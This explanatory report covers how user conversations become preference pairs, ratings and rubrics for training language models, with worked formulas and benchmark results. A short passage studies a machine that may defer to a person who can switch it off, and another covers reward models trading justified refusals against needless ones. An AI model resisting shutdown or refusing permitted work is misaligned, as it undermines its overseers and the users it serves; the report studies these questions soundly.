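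They trained three small models, first to imitate the preferred responses and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs without fitting a separate reward model. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, its loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss with a different score. A response's score is β times the log of the ratio between the model's current probability of writing it and its probability before DPO training began. DPO removes the step of training a separate reward model, but it uses the same labels, so the same information is missing.

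The training improved a small model called Phi 3 on two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares responses with those of a fixed baseline, its win rate, corrected for response length, rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions, its win rate rose from 15.4% to 32.4%.

It is less clear how much of this gain came from the users. Shi and colleagues also trained Phi 3 on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4 rather than users, and it reached 32.5% on AlpacaEval 2, so most of the gain did not require user complaints. They report that their pairs consistently beat UltraFeedback's, but when GPT-4 wrote the responses, Qwen 2 did slightly worse after training on their pairs than on UltraFeedback's (39.4% against 40.6%). The advantage is clearer on 540 test cases from WildChat users. Llama 3 trained on the users' pairs beat the UltraFeedback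 version in 45.5% of these cases and lost in 38.8%, and it won 50.8% when the judge could see the users' preferences.

The researchers chose those cases because the preferences in them resembled those of many other users. They say they wanted to learn what most people like. We can't conclude much about how well the results serve someone in Ana's position from a better average.

### Later methods that use people's own conversations

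Jin and colleagues also built pairs from complaints. Their classifier labelled 26.5% of all user messages in WildChat as further attempts with feedback, and a model used each one to rewrite its earlier response. The rewrite became the preferred response. In o3's overall judgement, training on these pairs raised the win rate against ChatGPT's original replies from 32.5% to 52.0%. A comparison model, trained on responses rewritten without the feedback, reached 46.3%. By that measure, about 6 of the 19.5 points gained depended on what the users had said.

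To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama reconstruct the assistant's side from the surrounding context. The rejected response in each pair is therefore one the user never saw, rather than the one they complained about. Llama may have made the same mistake in many cases.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, kept the real response as the rejected one, reasoning that people complain far more often than they praise. In their version of the WildFeedback data, users expressed dissatisfaction in 12% of conversations and satisfaction in 5%. For each complaint, the model being trained read the whole conversation, including the complaint, and wrote a new response, which became the preferred one. The researchers repeated this as the model improved. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, a 7-billion-parameter model's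 score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 55.1 to 58.3.

Wang and colleagues also found 491 conversations, out of nearly 89,000, in which a user was unhappy with one response and satisfied with the revision. These are the closest the data comes to a person's own comparison, since the same user reacted to both responses. Training on them alone barely changed the WildBench scores, which isn't surprising with so few examples.

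A method can prefer the first response even when the user complains about it. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) describes 65,606 pairs from 26,621 educational conversations, in which the assistant's first response is labeled preferred and its next one rejected. The paper argues that the first response answers the question most directly. It calls this a heuristic for short, factual dialogues and describes a human evaluation that supports it there. But if a student asked for a clearer explanation, *WildFeedback*'s method would reject the first response and this one would prefer it, because each label depends on what the method's builder assumes a follow-up message means.

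### Differences nobody asked for

In Ana's first pair, the preferred response is gentler, but it is also longer (30 words against 10), contains praise and mentions a particular scene. Ana didn't ask for any of these other differences, but labeling the response as preferred rewards them along with the gentleness. A reward model can't separate features that always vary together.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes pairs in which the preferred response came from a larger model and the other from a smaller one. The larger model's responses tended to be longer, so models trained on the pairs learned to write longer responses as well as better ones.

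Pairs built from old conversations have a similar problem, because a newer model usually writes the preferred response. To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues took Chatbot Arena responses that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, answer the same requests without seeing the complaints. A reward model that could see the complaint scored the new answer above the original 81% of the time. The figure was 89% when GPT-4o-mini also saw the complaint, so most of the contrast in these pairs comes from the change of model.

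They then compared GPT-4o-mini's two answers directly. The answer written with the complaint in view won only 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% when it was not. Some of that drop makes sense, because if a user's first message doesn't ask for brevity, a very short answer seems worse when judged on that message alone. The 48% is harder to explain. GPT-4o-mini may have stayed too close to the weak draft it was revising, or the reward model may have favored the kinds of answers it usually does, even when given the complaint.

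Training on the revised answers gave mixed results too. With WildChat data, the small model Vicuna scored 6.86 on the short questions of the MT-Bench benchmark when trained on revised answers, up from 6.38 when trained on answers written from scratch. On WildBench, its score was lower with revised answers, at 23.4 compared with 28.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already detailed, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

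Jin and colleagues found feedback more useful, and their filtering probably accounts for much of the difference. They used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original, along with other poor-quality data. Training added 23.4 points on their evaluation of real users' requests with the filter, and 2.5 without it. The filter removes bad rewrites, but it can also remove ones that give users what they asked for. If the reward model gives higher scores to long, warm answers, the filter may discard Ana's blunt ones.

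A builder can try to make the two responses differ only in the stated preference. For Ana's personal essay, the preferred response could be "You might not need the last paragraph. Readers already feel it." This 11-word response makes the same point as the blunt version, without praise or the kitchen scene. Ana might not consider it gentle, though, since she may want some praise. The transcript doesn't show whether she does, so a careful judge would set the pair aside or ask her.

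A model can also learn too little from closely matched pairs. The *Olmo 3* developers blamed the failure of one set of GPT-judged pairs on a lack of meaningful contrast, because capable models had written nearly all the responses. Wang and colleagues tested pairs in which the same model wrote both responses but saw the user's complaint for only one. On their full dataset, two rounds of training on such pairs lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 46.2. Shi and colleagues had improved their models with a very similar design, but they had first filtered the pairs against the users' preferences. Wang and colleagues may also have tuned this design less carefully than their own method, as researchers tend to do with a rival.

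### Using the complaint without a second response

One way to avoid unwanted differences between two responses is to have only one. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have the model reread its own response with the user's next message in view. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they calculate

A = log π(token | conversation, next message, earlier tokens) − log π(token | conversation, earlier tokens)

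Training makes a token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had strongly negative A values. When the next message was an unrelated arithmetic problem, the values were close to zero. This method assigns credit to each word, whereas a comparison label applies to the whole response. The credit depends on how the model interprets the complaint, so the model's own preferences can influence it.

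Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations modestly improved Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2. A smaller model improved more on that test but got slightly worse at maths and coding. In experiments on adapting models to individual preferences, the adapted model beat the original over 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. Language models played the users and judged the results, so these experiments don't show how well the method would work for a real person.

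Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on ratings of individual responses instead of pairs. They used a language model to rate each WildChat response on a four-step scale, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, based on the user's next message. About 82% of follow-ups in their initial sample expressed no clear feedback. After leaving out most such cases, they had 186,000 labelled responses. On a test designed to detect whether reward models favour length or style over accuracy, their larger model scored 69.7%, against 62.8% for the best of eight conventional models. On a more general benchmark, it scored 86.0%, against 95.1% for the best conventional model.

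The researchers also overruled the user and corrected the label in 572 cases, about 0.3% of the data, where the user had complained about a refusal that the researchers' language model classified as justified. When they retrained their smaller reward model without these corrections, its accuracy at preferring a proper refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a needless refusal rose from 72.0% to 97.0%.

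## How does a conversation become ratings, and what happens to strength and doubt?

Ana said that factual errors matter to her "far more" than clumsy sentences, and that she wasn't sure she wanted sentences rewritten. A comparison pair can't record the strength of the first preference or her doubt about the second. A rating seems better suited to recording at least the strength, because the distance between two numbers can show how much better one response is than another.

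### Giving a response a number

The simplest way to get a rating is to show someone a response and a scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used five-point ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On the helpfulness scale, 0 means not helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful.

A model judge needs the scale in writing. *From Weights to Words* (2026) contains a prompt that gives the judge the name of one quality, guidance on scoring it, an example that should score about 1 and another that should score about 4. The judge returns a whole number from 0 to 5. For Ana, the quality might be directness about arguments, with "You could perhaps revisit your second point" as the low example and "Your second point contradicts your first" as the high one.

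The developer who writes the rating guidance decides much of how a stated preference becomes a number. Suppose the developer assigns a 5 to a comment that catches a factual error and a 2 to one that only tidies a sentence. The gap of 3 is the developer's interpretation of Ana's "far more", and a gap of 2 would fit those words just as well. Because 5 is the top of the scale, a comment that catches three errors gets the same rating as one that catches a single error.

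### Fitting a reward model to ratings

Developers fit a reward model to ratings by regression, which means training it to predict the number itself. If s is the rating, the usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

If Ana gives a response 4 and the model predicts 2.5, the loss is 2.25, and training moves the prediction up. Regression gives every score its own target, whereas Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores. Wang and colleagues point out that regression scores tend to stay within the range of the scale and keep its meaning, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The scores from their best Bradley–Terry model ran from −33.5 to about 2.7 on one benchmark, and are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

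Regression loses information in a different place, when it combines several ratings of the same response. The prediction with the lowest average loss is the mean of those ratings, so two people who both give the response a 3 produce the same score as two people who give it a 1 and a 5. One person who gives it a 1 on Monday and a 5 on Friday also produces that score. Ratings can record how strong a preference is, but a reward model that outputs a single number still turns disagreement and doubt into a middling score.

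### Ratings and choices on the same data

For a long time, nobody could compare the two training methods fairly because public datasets had either ratings or choices, but not both in suitable form. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same prompts and responses. After rating each response in a pair, annotators chose one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could also mark both as unusable, but not as equally good. The researchers left that option out to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look more closely at small differences.

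Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers took the three most similar answers, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. They dropped 10% of the pairs because even those three answers were too far apart. They dropped a further 22% because the average rounded to zero, which happens when two people slightly favour one response and a third slightly favours the other. That left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, but removing the disagreements was bound to raise it.

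Each remaining pair had a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. The researchers trained reward models with three versions of the Bradley–Terry loss, where the gap is r(chosen) − r(rejected):

- plain: −log σ(gap)
- margin: −log σ(gap − m)
- scaled: −m log σ(gap)

If the gap is 1 and the annotators called the chosen response much better (m = 3), the plain loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. With the margin loss, a stronger preference needs a wider gap to reach the same loss. Scaling the loss has the same effect as including the pair three times in the training data.

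The table gives the results on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. Every model started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 |
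| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness first, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

These scores are now out of date. A refinement of the last model reached 94.1, the top score on a leaderboard of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. The comparison between methods remains more useful. Wang and colleagues conclude that regression and Bradley–Terry perform about equally well once the Bradley–Terry loss takes strength into account. With 2,985 tasks, chance moves a score near 92 by roughly half a point, so the difference between 92.7 and 93.0 means little. The 1.2 points that scaling added to plain Bradley–Terry are some evidence that scaling helps, but not strong evidence, and the margin version added nothing overall. When the researchers trained chat models with the equivalent versions of DPO, the three scored 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% on AlpacaEval 2, and these differences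 are well within the margin of error.

RewardBench tests only whether a reward model puts two responses in the right order, not whether it gets the size of the difference right. A model could get every strength wrong and still score 100, so RewardBench scores don't show that strength hardly matters.

### One choice carries no strength

Suppose the true gap between responses A and B is 0.1 for Ana and 10 for someone else. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that Ana picks A about 52 times in 100 and that the other person almost always does. If each of them chooses once and picks A, the two labels are identical and have the same effect on training. The loss on a single label keeps falling as the reward model's gap between A and B grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The gap the model learns depends on its other data and on when the developer stops training.

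When a person chooses A, the developer can infer the probable direction of the gap but nothing about its size. If the gap is tiny, the person is about equally likely to choose A or B. If it is huge, the developer still has to treat A and B as equally likely beforehand, because the gap could favor either response. A choice of A is therefore not even weak evidence of a large gap.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) measures how much information choices carry about the size of a difference. It uses existing data from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question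 when both answers are equally likely.) Response time carried more information about the size of the gap, at 0.035 bits. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap.

### What a 60/40 split can mean

Repeated choices can show how strongly people prefer one option to another, provided that the Bradley–Terry formula describes how they choose. If they pick A over B 60 times in 100, the best-fitting gap between their ratings is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Quite different situations can produce this same small gap.

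| Who made the 100 choices | Fitted gap | What would serve them |
|---|---|---|
| People who all mildly prefer A and sometimes pick B | 0.41 | A, though B would do |
| Ana, who hasn't made up her mind and answers differently on different days | 0.41 | Asking her again, or leaving the matter open |
| 60 people who strongly prefer A and 40 who strongly prefer B | 0.41 | Different responses for different people |

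The reward model receives the same labels in all three cases, so strength, doubt and disagreement become one number. Training can then magnify that number. The objective J from the start of this report reaches its maximum when the odds of writing A rather than B are e^(gap/β) times what they were in the starting model. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that started out equally likely to write either response would then write A about 98% of the time. People who mildly prefer A lose nothing, but the 40 people who strongly prefer B would almost never get it.

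Strength labels can change this outcome, so choosing a loss means deciding whose preferences count more. Suppose 60 people find A slightly better and 40 find B much better. Under the scaled loss, the 40 count three times each, for a total weight of 120 against 60. The best-fitting gap is −0.69, so B wins. Under the margin loss, the best-fitting gap is about 0.40 in favour of A, almost the same as without strength labels. Neither formula is obviously fairer. The scaled loss also assumes that one person's "much better" means as much as another's.

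Xing adds a further cause of near-even splits, which is that people may overlook a difference they would care about. Imagine a fluent comment that praises Ana's timeline when the timeline is wrong. She would mind a great deal if she noticed, but she may not notice. Xing writes the log-odds of a choice as

log-odds = b + a · Δ

where Δ is the difference the person would find after proper thought, a is the attention they give it, and b is a bias such as a habit of picking the first response. A difference of 4 with attention of 0.1 gives the same log-odds as a difference of 0.4 with attention of 1. Collecting more choices doesn't help, because only the product of a and Δ affects them.

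Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose the true order of three responses is A, B, C, and people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority is right about every pair, but with 100 choices per pair, A wins 120 times in total and B wins 128. When every pair has the same number of choices, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by total wins, so it puts B first.

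Xing examined real votes from Chatbot Arena and rejected the hypothesis that some set of single scores had generated them (p = 0.008). The departure was small, and the evidence for it weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes pool many people and prompts, which can produce the same pattern even when everyone pays attention. The analysis shows that the problem exists in practice, but not that inattention causes it or that it does much harm to a leaderboard.

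### Learning a new person's preferences from choices

A developer who wants to serve Ana in particular could give a reward model some of her choices to read and have it adjust to her without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) presents a proof that this approach fails when the model gets only the choices. The proof assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that people choose according to Bradley–Terry, and that the model is a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) with a single, simplified layer.

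For each past choice, this network subtracts the rejected response's features from the chosen response's features. It averages these differences and applies a fixed linear map that it learned from earlier people. Suppose there is just one feature and the two responses always differ on it by one unit. For a person whose weight on the feature is w, the average approaches tanh(w/2), which flattens out as w grows. Weights of 1, 2 and 4 give averages of 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. A multiplier of 2.16 recovers the first weight but turns the other two into 1.65 and 2.09. The network therefore underestimates strong preferences, and further choices don't correct the error. With many features, these errors can distort how the network trades one feature against another.

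Sun and colleagues describe adaptation from binary labels as "fundamentally impossible", even with expressive transformers and unlimited data, but their proof covers less than that. The obstacle is that a fixed linear map can't undo a curve. In the example, an average of 0.76 corresponds to exactly one weight, so ordinary logistic regression would recover that weight from enough choices. They acknowledge that they analysed a simplified network. Xing's result is harder to avoid because it applies to every method of learning from choices, but it depends on attention varying in ways the developer doesn't know.

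The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose is to record how long people take. They use a standard model from psychology in which evidence builds up at random, with a drift towards the better option, until it reaches one of two boundaries and the person decides. A stronger preference means a faster drift. If z is +1 or −1 depending on the choice, and t is the time taken in the model's units, then

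reward gap = ½ · E[z] / E[t]

For a person with a gap of 1, z averages 0.46 and t averages 0.23, and the formula returns 1. For a gap of 4, z averages 0.96 and t averages 0.12, and the formula returns 4. The curve cancels out, so a linear map is now enough.

In simulations, a small GPT-2 model (a design from 2019) predicted the choices of people unlike those in its training data with 69.4% accuracy from choices alone and 87.5% with response times. For people who resembled the training data, adding response times lowered accuracy slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%. In real data from 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks, adding response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar people from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model had 16 past choices, and from 58.1% to 60.5% when it had four.

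It's a real improvement for choices between snacks. The improvement may not carry over to comments on an essay, because most of the time goes into reading them, and a long pause may be due to an interruption. The formula also needs averages over several answers to the same pair. The theory gets these from groups of people with identical preferences, and Ana has no such group.

### When ratings and choices disagree

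Deriving choices from ratings could preserve the strength that choices alone leave out, but people may not rate and choose consistently, as Lichtenstein and Slovic found with bets. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found similar inconsistencies in feedback on language models. It compared ratings of responses that annotators saw one at a time with ratings of the same responses shown in pairs. After conversion to rankings, the two sets were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper's explanation is that annotators pay attention to different qualities when they see two responses side by side. Some of these cases may be a tie under one method and a narrow win under the other, which is less serious than a full reversal.

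The HelpSteer2-Preference data look far more consistent. The difference between two helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference, and 93.4% of strong preferences came with a rating difference of 3 or 4. That consistency may owe a lot to the procedure, since annotators saw both responses together and rated them just before choosing. Even so, when two responses had the same rating, annotators showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases, which suggests that a five-point scale is too coarse to register many differences people can see.

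Model judges have the same trouble with coarse scales. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gave both responses the same rating in 67% of pairs. In 3,662 pairs, its ratings tied even though the study's reference standard favoured one response. When it compared those responses directly, it chose one 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

Direct comparison can also create a preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Their average ratings for the two sets of responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, and neither difference was statistically significant. The same models still picked winners when they compared responses directly, and on many questions the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

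When a judge gives two responses the same rating but still prefers one, the preference may reflect a real difference that the scale was too coarse to show, or it may be noise. Repeating the comparison in both orders helps to tell which, since the judge should keep choosing the same response if the difference is real and split its choices about evenly if it is noise. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) supports this reading. It tested judges on school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and found that the judges' inconsistent verdicts fell mostly on close pairs. Inconsistency was also a poor guide to how well a judge's overall ranking matched the teachers'. A judge may therefore keep changing its answer about two responses because they are close.

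However, a stable verdict can still be unsound. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), which tested model judges of recorded speech, one judge gave louder recordings the same average rating as the originals but chose the louder version in 59% of direct comparisons. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that comparisons agree better with people's judgements than single ratings do, but are more prone to bias towards superficial traits such as length and tone. It also cites evidence that judges giving single ratings are easier to fool with responses designed for that purpose. When tone is part of the request, as in Ana's, it would be hard to tell from a comparison whether the judge had followed her wishes or its own bias.

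### Correcting for how people use scales

People also differ in how they use a scale. Suppose Ana's ratings average 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and another person's average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A 4 from Ana is then mild criticism, while a 3 from the other person is mild praise. A regression on the raw numbers still treats Ana's 4 as the better result.

The usual correction is to subtract each person's average and divide by their standard deviation:

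calibrated rating = (rating − person's mean) / person's standard deviation

Ana's 4 becomes −0.5 and the other person's 3 becomes +0.5. Calibration needs a fair number of ratings from each person, and it can remove real differences. If Ana gave high ratings because she happened to see better responses, calibration makes those responses look average. It also assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall, because it gives everyone's ratings the same spread. The weights that people assign to rubric criteria need similar care.

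Choices have this problem too, because people differ in how reliably they choose. In the experiment with tilted bars, the curve relating the true gap to people's choices was up to six times as steep for one person as for another. A 60/40 split from a careful person therefore implies a different gap than the same split from a careless one, and a developer who pools their labels can't adjust for the difference.

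Ratings can also be used to filter pairs. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a dataset of questions about European financial regulation, had three model judges rate two answers to each question separately. A pair entered the dataset only if all three judges rated the same answer higher, at least one of them by 1.5 points or more. 16.8% of the pairs met both conditions.

Filters like this one, and like the removal of the 22% in HelpSteer2-Preference, probably give cleaner training data, but they also remove close calls, doubtful cases and disagreements. The finished reward model still has to score responses in such cases. It will score one response higher than the other, with little or no training to keep the gap small.

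### Ties, doubt and options that people can't compare

The obvious way to record that someone has no preference is to let them declare a tie. A developer can train on a tie by counting it as half a win for each side:

loss = −½ log σ(gap) − ½ log σ(−gap)

This loss is lowest when the gap is zero, so the reward model learns to score the two responses equally, which is appropriate when the person is indifferent. The comparison prompt in *From Weights to Words* covers this case by letting the judge answer that the difference is negligible.

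A small bonus can help distinguish doubt from indifference. If Ana is indifferent between a comment that rewrites her sentence and one that only points to the problem, adding a minor benefit to one of them, such as a corrected typo, should make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent. She may need more experience of both, or the options may differ in ways she can't weigh against each other, such as a better sentence against one that is still hers. In the second case, the options are incomparable for her and may remain so however long she thinks.

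Annotation forms rarely allow for doubt. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the mildest answers were that one response or the other was slightly better. An annotator in doubt had to tick one of those or skip the task, so doubt appears in the data as a weak preference. The argument for forcing a choice has some support, since annotators found consistent differences between nearly half of the equally rated responses. The argument is less convincing when a person has no settled view on the question.

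Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a game in which a machine can act, do nothing or defer to a person who may switch it off. The machine learns what the person wants from their choices. If the person is fully rational, the machine always does best by deferring. But a person forced to choose between incomparable options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The machine interprets this as irrationality, which weakens the case for deferring, although the person made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues argue that such systems should not assume that preferences are complete, i.e. that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. They also prove that when people are not fully rational, the machine stays under supervision only if it keeps track of its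 own uncertainty about what they want. A reward model that outputs one number per response assumes complete preferences and does not track this uncertainty.

### Do model judges notice when a preference is undetermined?

A "cannot decide" option is useful only if the judge takes it when it should. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They gave each model a person's ranking of many items and questions about what that person would prefer. The answer followed from the ranking for only some of the questions.

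Suppose someone ranks pizza first, then sushi, burgers and tiramisu. They would rather have pizza and burgers than sushi and tiramisu, because they prefer pizza to sushi and burgers to tiramisu. But we can't tell from the ranking whether they would rather have pizza and tiramisu or sushi and burgers.

When the ranking settled a comparison, the models were right every time in eleven of twelve combinations of model and type of ranking, and 85% of the time in the twelfth. When the ranking left a comparison undetermined, they correctly answered "can't decide" only 0 to 20% of the time, although several versions of the prompt explicitly allowed that answer. They nearly always picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held more than 20. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption. When the researchers described the ranking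 in ordinary sentences about a person choosing a meal, the two models they retested were correct 0% and 2% of the time.

The models did better when the gap in the information was easier to see. When the question concerned an item missing from the ranking, the same two models recognised this in roughly a third to a half of cases. Results were mixed when the models had to work out from a list of separate pairwise preferences whether any chain connected two items. With the densest lists, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B almost always recognised when no chain existed, but they also missed most of the chains that did exist.

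When "not enough information to decide" was one of the options, all four models answered every undetermined chain question correctly. But Claude also chose that option on chain questions that did have an answer, and its accuracy on those fell from 100% to 33%. Gemini's stayed at 100%. Letting models write programs to solve the bundle questions didn't help at all, because they wrote the same assumption into the code.

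These were abstract puzzles, and a transcript, unlike a ranking, includes reasons and tone that may help a judge interpret it. Newer models may also do better. Still, no conversation covers every case, so a model judge that labels pairs from a transcript will constantly face comparisons that the transcript doesn't settle. The results suggest that it will usually pick a winner anyway. If it favours the response that satisfies the top-ranked wish, as the models did with bundles, it would turn Ana's "far more" into an absolute priority. A comment that caught one trivial factual slip would beat one that improved 20 sentences, which may well not be what she meant.

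Repeating the question might not expose the problem either. Hosseini and colleagues reran 60 undetermined bundle comparisons on two of the models with the randomness in their output turned off, and neither model ever abstained. A judge that applies the same unstated rule to thousands of pairs will produce consistent labels, and a reward model will learn the rule as though Ana had stated it. A better safeguard is to include a "cannot decide" option and test the judge on pairs that the transcript clearly settles and pairs that it clearly doesn't. The developer can then see how often the judge guesses and how often it abstains unnecessarily.

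### Ana's doubt about rewriting

Suppose a developer shows Ana two comments on the same clumsy sentence. One rewrites it, and the other explains what is wrong and leaves the rewriting to her. If she has to choose once and happens to pick the rewrite, her label is the same as that of someone who loves having sentences rewritten. If the developer asks her ten times and she splits evenly, the gap between the comments' fitted scores is zero. If she rates both comments 3 out of 5, regression also gives them equal scores.

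When Ana's doubt is recorded as equal scores, the starting model's habit determines what the trained model does about the question she left open. With no difference in reward, the trained model keeps rewriting sentences about as often as the starting model did, and the developer couldn't tell from the training data that this had happened.

The developer could instead leave these pairs out of Ana's data, record her remark separately as a doubt, and ask her again after she has seen both sorts of comment on a few real drafts. A third response may also help, which points out the problem and asks whether she would like a suggested rewrite. Someone who can't choose between two options may still clearly prefer to be asked, and a comparison pair or a rating can record that preference. Ana might tire of the question by the fifth draft, but by then she would probably know whether she wants suggested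 rewrites.

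## How does a conversation become a rubric?

A rubric splits the overall judgment recorded by a rating or a comparison label into separate questions. This suits a transcript, because people often state their wishes one at a time. A person or a language model rewrites each wish as a criterion that a judge can check, and gives it a weight. Ana's remark that a factual error matters far more than a clumsy sentence could become two criteria, "points out the factual error" with a weight of 7 and "points out the clumsy sentence" with a weight of 1. The developer then needs a way to turn the judge's checks into a reward.

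### From checks to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested two ways of doing this. In explicit aggregation, a model judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives the response one overall mark from 1 to 10, which the developer rescales to between 0 and 1.

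One of the medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential criteria (use the right formula, recommend about 150 milliequivalents), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, so this rubric has a total weight of 5.3. A response that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion still scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A judge giving one overall mark could fail that response because a doctor who followed it would give the wrong dose.

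The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. Language models had written the rubrics in advance from reference answers. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and the update favoured those that scored higher than the others.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Its scores were up to 31% higher (relative) than those from training on a 1-to-10 mark without a rubric on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using the same rubric for every prompt worked less well than using one written for each prompt. But GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so some of the larger gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller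 gain is more trustworthy because GPQA-Diamond questions have right answers.

The weights made little difference. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, a model trained with the importance labels scored 37.2% and one trained without them scored 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The weights may have mattered little because a good medical answer tends to meet most of the criteria at once, so the judge rarely has to trade one against another. They would matter more for someone like Ana, whose wishes can conflict.

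### CoVal: criteria from the public

About 1,000 members of the public wrote or rated the criteria in OpenAI's CoVal dataset, released in January 2026. They completed a structured task rather than an interview, in a study that also led to changes in OpenAI's Model Spec. Each person saw up to 20 invented requests on contested subjects. For each request, they ranked four responses, which a language model had written to reflect different views of the ideal answer. They then rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), with ratings further from zero showing that they cared more. They could also write and rate their own criteria. Because they did this after the ranking, the four responses probably influenced what they wrote.

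Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove entries that weren't criteria (such as "+1"), were unclear or irrelevant, or seemed too subjective or self-contradictory for a judge to apply. About 15,000 items remained across 986 prompts, an average of 15.4 per prompt.

CoVal-full keeps all of these, including those that conflict. A language model, with human review, turned the items into CoVal-core by rewriting them so that every weight was positive, merging duplicates and aiming to keep up to four highly rated, mutually compatible items per prompt. About 95% of prompts ended up with four.

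The scoring rule for CoVal-full gives each item a weight, which is its mean rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A response's score is the sum of the weights of the items it satisfies, divided by the highest achievable sum. Here is an invented rubric with three items.

| Item | Mean rating | Raters | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +8 | 16 | 8 × 2 = 16 |
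| Second | +10 | 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Third | −5 | 1 | −5 × 1 = −5 |

The best possible response satisfies the first two items and avoids the third, for a sum of 26. A response that satisfies the first and third has a sum of 16 − 5 = 11, so its score is 11/26, or about 0.42. CoVal-core's score is the share of its items that the response satisfies.

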